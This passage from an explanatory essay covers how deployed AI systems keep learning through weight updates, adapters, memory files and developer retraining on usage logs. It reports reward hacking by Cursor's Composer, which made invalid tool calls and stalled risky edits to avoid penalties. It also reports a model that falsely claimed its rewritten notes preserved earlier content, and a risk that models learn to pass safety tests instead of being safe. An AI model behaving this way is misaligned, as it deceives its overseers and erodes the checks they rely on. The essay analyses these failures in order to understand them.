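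The model still gave sentences stating the forgotten facts a higher probability than the original model did, keeping 57–67% of the increase from training. After bare repetition, 70% of the wrong answers about forgotten facts contained the most recently written fact. O'Neill concludes that later training leaves much of a fact in place but redirects the questions that used to lead to it. This evidence is indirect, because a model can give a sentence a higher probability without being able to use the fact it states. Still, the evidence means that a model's failure to answer a question is poor proof that it has lost the information.

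Some training methods did much less damage. In separate runs, O'Neill compared how well the model kept earlier facts with how its general abilities changed. One successful method was distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's output probabilities. Only the teacher had the new fact in its prompt.

| How the model learned twenty facts in sequence | Accuracy on earlier facts afterwards | Change in general ability |
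|---|---|---|
| Bare repetition | 1% | −66 points |
| Bare repetition with a strong penalty on drift | 36% | −5 points |
| Best ordinary fine-tuning | 53% | −16 points |
| Distillation from the model's own latest version | 21% | −31 points |
| Distillation from the frozen original model | 54% | +2 points |

When the teacher was the model's own latest version, each round passed on the damage from the round before. Using the frozen original as the teacher avoided this, but the model still lost nearly half its facts. The drift penalty made the model learn each fact less well to begin with.

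CLaaS and O'Neill's study seem to reach different conclusions about whether the weights are a good place to store new experience. This may be partly because they tested different kinds of learning. Fallah and colleagues trained one general habit, sticking to the rules under pressure, and each new scenario gave more practice at it. O'Neill wrote unrelated facts into the weights, and these competed with one another and with what the model had already learned. The wholesaler's afternoon produced both kinds of learning. Checking the last line of an export is a habit that would also help elsewhere, while the way to reopen a closed order is an isolated fact. O'Neill's results suggest keeping such facts in the context, though he tested only small models and used deliberately odd facts. The varied material may also have lasted better partly because it changed the weights less.

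### Shared weights or an add-on for each customer

In another comparison, O'Neill separately varied how the model learned the earlier facts and how it learned the later ones. Using varied material for the later facts improved retention of the earlier ones by 37.6 percentage points. How the model had learned the earlier facts made no detectable difference. If many customers' lessons went into one set of weights, whether the model retained the wholesaler's lesson could therefore depend on how carefully the developer trained it on the other customers' lessons, and the wholesaler would have no way to protect its own.

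Giving each customer an adapter avoids this problem. The most common kind, called LoRA, leaves a large grid of weights W alone and adds the product of two thin grids, so that the model computes with

W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. One server can keep a single base model and add a different adapter for each customer. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and points out that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

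Separate adapters keep one customer's lessons from overwriting another's, but they also keep those lessons from helping other customers. Each customer therefore starts near the beginning of its own experience curve, where costs are highest. Forgetting can also still occur within a single adapter. The wholesaler's fiftieth lesson can interfere with its first because both change the same 131,000 numbers.

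Google Research's Titans design builds something similar into the model. As Transformer describes it, a small memory module changes its own weights when the input is surprising, while the larger core stays frozen. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) object in *Tell Me What To Learn* that existing designs of this kind give users no control over what the model remembers, and they propose letting people direct it in ordinary language. A wholesaler could then tell the model to remember the export bug but not customers' names.

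### Fast learning in text, slow learning in weights

A system can also store what it learns partly in text and partly in weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between improving a model's instructions and updating its weights. A second, fixed model reads the attempts and errors of the model being trained and proposes better instructions for the task. The system keeps four to eight sets of instructions that work well on different problems. The model being trained then goes through six rounds of weight updates while using them, and the cycle repeats. The instructions hold details of the task that would otherwise have to go into the weights.

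The combined method matched the best result of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third of the training steps on two tasks, predicting the output of programs and checking claims against several documents. On the third task, mathematics, it needed about 30% fewer steps. At the same level of performance, it had changed the original model's output probabilities by up to 70% less than ordinary reinforcement learning had.

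The difference was largest when the task changed during training. Tiwari and colleagues trained for 200 steps each on checking claims, predicting program output and answering physics questions, in that order and without restarting. In the second stage, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score from 18.5% to only 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%. In another test, a model first trained on mathematics by ordinary reinforcement learning fell to about 0% when it moved on to checking claims, and never recovered. It had lost the ability to learn the new task, a problem that researchers call loss of plasticity and that is separate from forgetting.

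These were training runs on questions with checkable answers, without live customers. If the results carry over to deployment, a retained gain would probably be split between the instructions and the weights. For example, the steps for reopening closed orders might be in the instructions and the habit of checking exports in the weights. If the wholesaler changed AI supplier, it could keep a copy of the instructions but would lose the habit.

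### Applying the three tests

Skill stored in the weights would remain if the wholesaler's files were erased. O'Neill's experiments show this directly, since the model answered without seeing the facts in its context. Soon after varied training, it got 71–72% of the questions right, compared with almost none for the original model. But its accuracy fell to 46% over twenty later writes to the weights, so further updates can erode a skill that deleting the files would not affect.

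If the wholesaler switches to another model, it loses the skill stored in the old model's weights, since even an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Its best chance of transferring the skill is to keep the saved episodes and their scores, and use them to train the new model. A contract that gives a customer its adapter but not its episodes may therefore be worth less than it seems.

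If the update went into shared weights, a second wholesaler's first instance has the lesson from the start. If it went into the first firm's adapter instead, the second firm gets the lesson only if whoever runs the server loads that adapter for it. Loading it is technically trivial, so only the operator's policy and contracts prevent the transfer.

In all these cases the skill is in the model, or in an adapter that counts as part of it, but the model does not control what happens to that skill. Whoever runs the servers can copy the new weights to a thousand machines, load last week's checkpoint, or stop serving that version to a customer whose work produced it. With a hosted service like CLaaS, the company operating the service has this control. The wholesaler would have it if it ran an open model on its own computers. Going back to last week's checkpoint to remove a bad lesson also removes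 everything useful the model has learned since, and researchers do not know how to reliably remove one lesson and leave the rest. Using a separate adapter for each customer limits the loss to that customer.

### When the model writes its own lessons

So far, people or their programs have decided what goes into the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, SEAL, that gives part of that decision to the model. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it, called a self-edit, which is usually a list of implications. SEAL trains an adapter on the list, then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. If the score goes up, SEAL trains the model to write more lists of that kind.

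The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on its own lists raised this to 39.7% before it had practiced writing them, and to 47.0% after two rounds of practice. That is slightly more than the 46.3% it got from lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The method takes a lot of compute, since scoring one list means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined, as O'Neill's results would suggest.

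SEAL's model wrote the study notes, but the researchers chose the passages and supplied the questions used to judge the notes. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself. That could include gathering new data or rewriting the software around the model, but the follow-up also restricts the model to producing training data and settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own data from arbitrary experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. According to the article, nobody had yet demonstrated this.

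If a model did choose its own lessons, the operator would still hold the new weights and could copy or delete them as before. But the model's outputs would influence what later versions know and how they behave, and the operator might not understand why the model had chosen a particular lesson. At the wholesaler, a model might keep the episodes that ended with a satisfied clerk, including some where the clerk was satisfied only because the export looked complete.

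A score from outside the model limits this if it measures the right thing. In SEAL, a useless self-edit earns no reward because it doesn't help the model answer the researchers' questions. Writing such questions for every document is slow, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. The method could then learn from far more text, but the same model would write both the training material and the test. If it misunderstood the stock-control program, the same error could go into both, and the updated model would pass.

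### The tested model is no longer the one in use

Test reports and safety reviews refer to one exact set of weights, so they would start to go out of date with the first update during use. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made this point at Davos in January 2026, saying that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this could happen to an imaginary coding assistant without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with the assistant for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have good reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it refuses less and less. What it learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so ordinary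 forgetting could also weaken those refusals.

Such side effects are plausible because training a model on one subject can affect its responses on others. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) found that learning one new fact can cause a model to apply it inappropriately in unrelated contexts. Evaluators therefore need to retest more than the topics an update covered.

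One reply is to let the model change only within a measured distance of the version that passed, and to require new tests if it goes further. Across O'Neill's twelve training conditions, models whose output probabilities had moved further from the original had generally lost more ability. But when he added the drift penalty, the models recovered more than sixty points of general ability while the measured distance stayed large. A limit based on this measure of distance could therefore block harmless updates. It could also miss a harmful change in how the model behaves in rare situations, because that would hardly affect an average over ordinary prompts.

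The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model responsible for safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Freezing the base model and training only an adapter does not achieve this, because the model's behaviour depends on both. In CLaaS, changes to an adapter alone raised obedience to the rules from 27.2% to 75.2%, so such changes could presumably weaken it as well.

The most direct answer to the objection is to test every update before it goes into service. The Initiative warns that a model could learn from continuous evaluation how to pass tests instead of how to be safe. An operator can keep the model from learning directly from the tests by testing a separate frozen copy and keeping those conversations out of the replay buffer. Even then, if the operator discards every update that fails and keeps every update that passes, it gradually selects for models that do well on those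 particular tests, so it needs to introduce new tests.

The time needed for review is the harder limit. If a thousand customers each had an adapter that was updated every night, there would be 365,000 updated adapters a year, far too many for a review that takes experts weeks. Operators could run a short automatic check on every update and a full review at intervals, and log the data used for each update so that they could trace problems later. Checking a model's internal workings might eventually take less work than testing its answers. For instance, a check could confirm that the features behind the model's refusals are still there. The Initiative considers this promising but notes that current methods are based on the assumption that the model doesn't change.

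An operator could also collect a week's updates, test the combined result and release it as a new version. Users would then always have a tested model, but the wholesaler would wait a few days instead of a few minutes for its lesson to take effect.

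## Memory features and files that carry lessons between sessions

Training the wholesaler's lesson into new weights and testing them takes days at best, so a written note is faster. An instance that works out how to reopen a closed order can save the method to a file, and an instance that starts a minute later can read it, with no change to the tested weights. For now, notes like this are the main way a deployed AI system can improve between releases. But the developer tested the weights without the notes, so a bad note can still cause behaviour that no tester saw.

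### How a note gets from one instance to the next

At the end of a task, an instance writes some text, and software stores it outside the model. When a later task begins, the software or the new instance searches the store, and the results go into the new instance's context. The new instance does not remember the earlier session and has only this text from it.

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built this loop for agents that operate websites. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system then writes several short items, which give strategies drawn from successful attempts or warnings drawn from failed ones. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. To choose items for the next task, the software compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when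 texts have similar meanings. It adds the closest matches to the agent's instructions.

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, write a similar loop as two steps:

answer(i) = Gen(task(i), M(i))

M(i+1) = Cur(M(i), task(i), answer(i))

Here M(i) is the text of the notes when task i arrives. Gen is the model solving the task with the notes in its context. Cur is the same model under different instructions, deciding what to add to the notes, correct or drop. The weights don't change, so anything the system learns from one task to the next must be in M.

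The timing of an agent's notes matters. In the bank experiment described earlier, Tablan and colleagues let agents save notes only after a conversation had ended and a verdict on it had arrived. Otherwise, an agent could have saved a confident mistake for later agents to follow.

Good notes are also hard to write. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh instance doesn't, then guess how that instance will react to the note. By the end of a day's work, an instance may not be able to tell whether it learned something that day or in training.

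The wholesaler's memory store might hold one clerk's preference for figures without tax, a record of the afternoon's successful and failed attempts, and a procedure for reopening closed orders. Researchers call a reusable procedure a *skill*. It can be written as instructions or as code, such as a script that counts the lines in an export. A skill helps with the work whoever asks for it, unlike the clerk's preference, which matters only when an instance is serving her.

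The form of a note affects how useful it is. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, stored coding experience in four forms and gave the notes to GPT-5-mini to use on other kinds of coding task. With no notes, the model solved 52.3% of the tasks on average, with three attempts at each. Full records of earlier commands and their results raised this to 53.4%, extracted workflows to 53.8%, and summaries to 54.6%. General insights that mentioned no particular files did best, at 56.0%. The notes helped mostly by passing on working habits, such as checking the required format and testing a change before submitting it. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains.

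### What ChatGPT and Claude save

The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude mostly store facts about the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the user's role, the people in their life and work, their preferences, and details of their projects. A workaround for a stock-control program could count as a project detail, so these features can retain lessons about work too. The table compares Anthropic's memory feature with the one described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, both as of late 2026.

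| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and, on some plans, files and connected apps | Chats, and longer tasks that run in Anthropic's cloud |
| What the user can read | A summary that may omit details | Every saved topic |
| What the user can change | Correct or delete remembered information | Edit or delete any topic, or permanently erase them all |
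| Effect of deleting a chat | A separate saved memory may remain | Memory entries made from the chat remain |
| What an organisation's administrators control | Supported memory settings and permissions | Whether members may use memory, but not what their entries say |

Turning memory off is different from erasing it. When the owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan turns memory off, the existing entries remain, members cannot view or delete them, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns memory back on. In ChatGPT, removing a remembered detail can require deleting the memory, the original chat, and any file or connected source that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A tester comparing a system with and without its memory therefore has to check more than whether memory is turned off.

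Users can move their memories between competing AI products. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells them to ask their old AI service to list everything it has stored and paste the answer into Claude. They can take Claude's memories elsewhere in the same way, since the memories are ordinary text. Anthropic calls the import feature experimental and warns that it may not always work.

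These features can store a lesson where the rest of the firm doesn't benefit from it. If the wholesaler's clerk works out the trick with closed orders in her own Claude account, the lesson goes into that account's memory. The owner of the firm's plan can't open her entries in the settings, although standard data exports include them. A colleague's instance starts without the lesson unless somebody copies it. In the car plant, by contrast, a correction to the line helped whoever worked there next.

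### The same model with and without its notes

The most dramatic result comes from the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Under Suzgun and colleagues' method, the share of puzzles GPT-4o solved rose from 10% to 99%. Early in the test, it wrote a short Python program that tried every combination, stored the program in its notes, and used it from then on. With the same instructions but notes that were always kept empty, it solved 19%, so nearly all the gain came from what it had stored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same opportunity but kept doing the arithmetic without a program, and improved only from 12% to 14%.

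Other gains shrink when the model without notes gets the same instructions. On 30 questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, Claude's score rose from 7 to 15 with notes. But it got 11 right with empty notes, because the method's instructions also told it how to approach problems and use code. About half of the gain therefore came from better instructions rather than experience.

The gains were smaller but more consistent on web tasks, which are closer to office work. Ouyang and colleagues tested three models on simulated websites, including online shops and forums. With notes, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps, and they made both improvements without being told which attempts had succeeded.

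Better feedback can produce better notes. Mistral Large completed 5 of the 97 bank tasks in the first round and 14 in the fourth when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. It reached 23 when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. In a real firm, staff who already know how to do the job would supply the corrections, so some of the skill in the file would come from them.

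A newer method stores reusable routines for solving problems. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) compares it with ACE, or Agentic Context Engineering, in which a model keeps revising a body of advice to itself. On 43 competition problems, an ordinary tool-using agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 44.2%. ACE raised this to 60.5%, and the library of routines raised it to 79.1%. On the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACE scored 76.7%, above the ordinary agent's 69.8% but below the 79.1% that the same model scored by reasoning step by step without notes. The library solved one more problem than step-by-step reasoning did.

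### Notes that mislead or get in the way

In some experiments, notes make a model perform worse. *XferAgent* (2026) tested several memory methods on 301 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% correctly without memory. Every competing memory method lowered that score, while XferAgent's own method raised it to 52.2%. One of the competing methods slightly helped an older open model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Perhaps a strong model gains less from the advice and is hurt more by the distraction, but two models are too few to establish that.

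In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people had prepared raised agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. But as *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agents wrote each skill after seeing the task, for immediate use, so the skills contained no experience from earlier work. The experiment shows that a model gains little by writing itself instructions from what it already knows, which isn't strong evidence against letting models write their own procedures in general. *FinSkillBench* (2026) similarly found that self-written skills for investment tasks took up context and extra turns but rarely improved accuracy.

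Automatic methods that repeatedly improve a skill can work much better than having an agent write it unaided. In *Skill∞* (2026), agents passed 60.7% of SkillsBench tests with automatically optimised skills, 56.4% with skills prepared by people, 45.5% with no skill and 42.9% with skills they wrote unaided. The difference between 42.9% and 60.7% suggests that a model can produce a useful skill if something checks and revises its drafts.

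Kim and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent solved without notes but failed with them. Some notes resembled the task on the surface but rested on assumptions that were wrong for it. Others contained advice that was good practice in general but did not suit the task. Notes about testing could also make the agent overconfident, so that it relied on its own superficial checks and missed a requirement. At the wholesaler, a note to count the lines in every export could lead an instance to approve a file with the right number of lines and the wrong prices.

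More notes can help, and Kim and colleagues found that performance rose as they enlarged the collection. But this depends on finding the relevant notes and leaving out the rest. *GRASP* (2026) found that two simple memory methods fell below the no-skills score as their memories accumulated, and that a third method's score changed by more than 20 points between one saved state and the next. In Suzgun and colleagues' tests, Claude answered 8 of 30 questions correctly with the whole history pasted into its context, and 15 with curated notes. The curated notes also raised Claude's average use from 370 to 1,831 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

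Rewriting notes to save space can erase some of their content. Suzgun and colleagues saw models replace part of their notes with a remark that the earlier content was preserved, without copying it. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which compressing the context lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some rules about how the model should behave.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* roughly calculates how long a model could keep adding notes before running out of room. Suppose a model can see a million tokens and needs half of them for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. The essay presents these invented numbers as close to a worst case, since most notes could just point to the file with the details. A later version of the model could also compress the notes it inherits.

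### Giving one model's notes to another

If the skill is in the file, a different model should be able to use it. When Tablan and colleagues swapped notes between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, both models improved. Mistral gained far more because Sonnet's notes covered 49 tasks that Sonnet had solved and Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral's covered only 7 such tasks for Sonnet. On those tasks, each model succeeded about 31% of the time with the other's notes. Seven tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but these rates give no sign that notes transfer better from a strong model to a weak one.

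Kim and colleagues swapped general coding insights between three models. The first three rows of the table show averages over three sets of coding tasks, with one attempt counted per task. The last two rows come from *MemCollab*, in which Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model the notes of a larger one from the same family.

| Model reading the notes | Tasks | No notes | Another model's notes | Its own notes |
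|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Coding | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coding | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Coding | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 52.2% | 50.6% (Qwen2.5-32B) | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Short programs (HumanEval) | 42.7% | 34.1% (Qwen2.5-32B) | 42.7% |

In the coding swaps, GPT-5-mini got about a tenth of its usual gain from DeepSeek's notes and nearly half from Qwen's. Qwen got its full gain from GPT-5-mini's notes. All of these gains are small, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

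Chang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the skill is simply in the file. On HumanEval, the 32B model's notes raised its own score from 68.3% to 79.3% but lowered the 7B model's by 8.6 points, even though the 7B model could read all of them. Chang and colleagues suggest that the notes mixed knowledge of the task with the larger model's preferences and habits. A smaller model may also fail to carry out advice that helps a larger one.

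To fix this, they compared different models' attempts at the same problem and recorded what separated success from failure. With these notes, the 7B model reached 67.0% on MATH500 and 74.4% on HumanEval. Comparing several attempts by the same model had already brought it to 73.3% on HumanEval, so the second model added almost nothing on those short programs, though it was important for mathematics.

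Notes from another model can also help with some tasks and hurt with others. *GRASP* gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, a library of medical-task skills developed with GPT-5.4. On tasks unlike those used to build the libraries, gpt-oss-120b scored 77.8% with GPT-5.4's library and 56.3% with its own. On familiar tasks it did better with its own library, scoring 88.8% compared with 76.0% with GPT-5.4's. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), an eight-billion-weight model did better on image-based questions with other models' memories than with its own, while larger models did about the same or slightly worse.

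The most relevant swap for a deployer is from an old model to its replacement. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* took libraries that Gemini 2.5 Flash had built and gave them unchanged to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The newer model scored between 10.7 and 32.8 points higher with the libraries than without them on each of the five tasks. *SkillAdam* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini averaged 81.3% of GPT-5.5's score when it used skills developed with the larger model. That figure overstates the transfer, because GPT-5.4-mini would have scored something without any skills.

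### Is the file a tool, or part of what learned?

On one view, the model has gained nothing, because its weights are unchanged and the file is a tool, like a manual. SkillsBench fits this view, since agents improved most with instructions that people had written, and few would say a model had learned something because somebody gave it good instructions. The Python program for the Game of 24 is an even clearer case, because any model that can run code could use it.

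The other view is that the model and its files do the work together, and that this combination has learned. Gradient Flow defines continual learning as a deployed system turning its own experience into a lasting improvement, whether through memory, revised instructions or new weights. This view also matches the customer's experience, since a clerk at the wholesaler whose exports used to lose a line and no longer do has little reason to care where the correction is stored. The file also differs from an ordinary manual because instances of the model wrote it from their own mistakes.

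If the file is only a tool, a new model of similar ability should get most of the benefit, but if the skill depends on the combination of file and model, much of the benefit should disappear when the model changes, as it did for surgeons who moved between hospitals. The experiments found both results, and the subject of the notes seems to explain part of the difference. Rules for handling bank customers and tested routines transferred well. Advice on how to reason through mathematics transferred badly from the 32B model to the 7B one, perhaps because it depended on how the larger model reasons. The wholesaler's trick with closed orders resembles the bank rules because it is a fact about the stock-control program and would be just as true for a model from another company.

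The wholesaler controls the file on its server, whether the file is seen as a tool the model uses or as part of a combined system that learns. If the wholesaler deletes it, the model has lost a tool on the first view and the system has lost a skill on the second, but on both views neither the model nor its developer could have prevented the deletion. If the developer withdraws the model, the wholesaler still has the file.

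### How the deployer can end up with the skill

Suppose the wholesaler keeps one folder of notes on its own server. Every instance reads the relevant notes before a task and proposes additions afterwards. A new clerk's instance and an instance in another branch then benefit from last year's mistakes. If the wholesaler switches AI supplier, it points the new model at the same folder. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a similar handover for a model that answers a company's phones, where each new version inherits and tidies the previous version's notes.

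Spark, the memory system in Tablan and colleagues' experiment, works like this folder. The agents store nothing themselves, and any agent with access to the same store can use what another has learned, whichever model it runs on. Tablan and colleagues describe the result as knowledge an organisation can hand to any of its agents. However, a deployer that rents its memory from a vendor depends on a new supplier, so it needs the right to export a complete copy in a format other software can read.

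A deployer that uses models from several developers can also keep all their lessons in one folder, while each developer would normally see only its own model's work. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* found that skills built from several models' work reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills built from one model's work.

Much of such a folder would be of little use elsewhere. The same study developed skills for handling PDF files in two job roles, one focused on executive summaries and the other on extracting data. Each skill improved performance in its own role, by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but reduced it by 4.8 to 7.5 points in the other. A competitor that stole the wholesaler's folder might therefore gain little unless it ran the same program in much the same way. The wholesaler would also need to check which notes suit which departments.

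A firm can own the file without anyone there understanding it. Spark merges similar notes, removes old ones and derives new rules that no agent wrote, and in the experiment no person reviewed these changes. After a year, a wholesaler could own thousands of rules that none of its staff had read. It could easily delete them all, but it might not know which one was causing a mistake. Its control is more useful if someone approves changes and keeps earlier versions. Gradient Flow expects many firms to adopt memory with human approval before they let models update their own weights, because notes are cheap and easy to reverse.

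The deployer still needs a model that can read the notes. If the developer of a closed model ends the service, the notes are useless until the deployer finds a replacement. A deployer can avoid this by running an open-weights model, such as Mistral Large, on its own computers. If the wholesaler uses a hosted model, every note an instance reads passes through the host's servers as part of the context. The wholesaler may own the only complete folder, but its contract and settings determine whether the developer can keep copies of the notes and train on them.

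## Retraining by the developer on usage logs

If the wholesaler's contract lets the developer keep and train on its sessions, the next version of the model could learn the lesson about closed orders without anyone copying the wholesaler's file. A better version may also attract more customers, whose sessions give the developer more to train on. People in the AI industry call this loop a *data flywheel*.

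### From a log to a new version

The company behind the code editor Cursor has a model, Composer, that edits code and runs commands at a user's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in unusual detail how the company retrains Composer on its users' reactions.

Cursor's editor records what happens after Composer acts, such as whether the user keeps an edit, undoes it or writes back to complain. Cursor turns these reactions into *rewards*, numbers that are higher for behaviour the company wants more of. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, then uses reinforcement learning to change the model's weights so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

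The result is a new checkpoint, which could be worse than the old one in ways nobody expected. Cursor therefore runs it through tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the checkpoint shows no significant loss of ability, Cursor releases it, and users' reactions to it start the next cycle.

A retraining cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new checkpoint several times a day. This is close to learning during use, except that Cursor pools many sessions into one update and tests the result before releasing it. Five hours is enough time for automatic tests but not for an expert review that takes weeks.

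By releasing new versions often, Cursor can train each one mostly on users' reactions to that version. This helps because a reaction shows how well one version behaved, and it becomes a poorer guide once training has changed that behaviour. Fallah and colleagues had the same problem in CLaaS, where training became unstable when it reused episodes from much earlier versions.

Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users over the same period. The tests covered Composer 1.5 in Auto, a setting where Cursor chooses the model.

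| Measure | Change | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% | Users may fail to notice a faulty edit |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | A more agreeable reply may head off a complaint |
| Waiting time | −10.3% | Less thorough work is also faster |

An A/B test is better evidence of learning than a chart of quality against usage, because money for extra chips or researchers can't explain a difference between two groups using the product at the same time. However, these are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. The gains are also small, although they could add up over many cycles.

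Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns by comparing the attempts. With a real user, it normally gets only one attempt at a request. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Usage logs therefore add information about how people phrase requests, what they accept and when they lose patience. This fits von Hippel and Tyre's finding that some problems with a new machine appear only once people use it.

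### How Tab learned to make fewer suggestions

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. At the average rate, Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

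Tab's reward is simpler than Composer's. In Jain's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The expected reward is 0.35 for a suggestion with a 60% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

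To raise the average reward J, the training program estimates this direction of change in the weights:

∇J = average of [∇ log π(a given s) × R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, π is the probability the model gave to doing it, and R is the reward. The first factor is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The program changes the weights in that direction after a positive reward and in the opposite direction after a negative one. The average is correct only if the actions come from the model that the program is updating, so Cursor needs fresh data after every step.

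The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For instance, if users accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. By this measure, Tab mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a useful skill but a different one from writing better code.

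### How Composer avoided bad scores

Staying silent when unsure is what Cursor wanted from Tab. Composer found similar ways to avoid negative rewards that Cursor didn't want.

Composer works by issuing tool calls, such as a command to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task. Training made ordinary failed attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 100%, invalid calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

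Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is often the right thing to do, which made the problem harder to recognise. But the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and without a correction the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

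Jackson and colleagues argue that such *reward hacking* is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. They add that each attempt works like a bug report for the training system. This is a good argument when users notice the failure. But the clerk at the wholesaler might be pleased with an export without noticing that its last line was missing. The log would then record a satisfied user, and training would reinforce the mistake.

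### Why the developer learns faster than any instance

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that this kind of central learning would probably dominate advanced AI. Drexler's example was self-driving cars, where a manufacturer combines the experience of many vehicles, improves the software and sends it back to all of them. This was a counterexample to the common picture of an AI agent learning as a person does, from its own mistakes.

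N agents that work at once and share their records gather experience N times as fast as one agent. A thousand instances gather a thousand hours of experience in one hour, while a single instance would need about six weeks without a break. The training cost per agent also falls to 1/N of the total, because copying a trained model costs no more than downloading software.

Pooling lessons also reduces the need for human supervision. If every agent needed human advice the first time it met a common problem, the burden might be intolerable, but a developer that pools the lessons needs the advice only once per problem. Drexler adds that if the developer promptly corrects each new kind of error, the chance that any particular one of N agents will run into it is at most 1/N.

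Even with a cycle of a few hours, like Cursor's, other instances can repeat an error before the next update. A silent fault like the wholesaler's export bug may go unnoticed for much longer. Pooling also can't speed up learning about events that no instance has reached yet, so a thousand instances can't learn in one hour what happens at the wholesaler's year-end stocktake. Drexler limits the argument to agents that have similar tasks, and the more their work differs, the less each one gains from the others' records.

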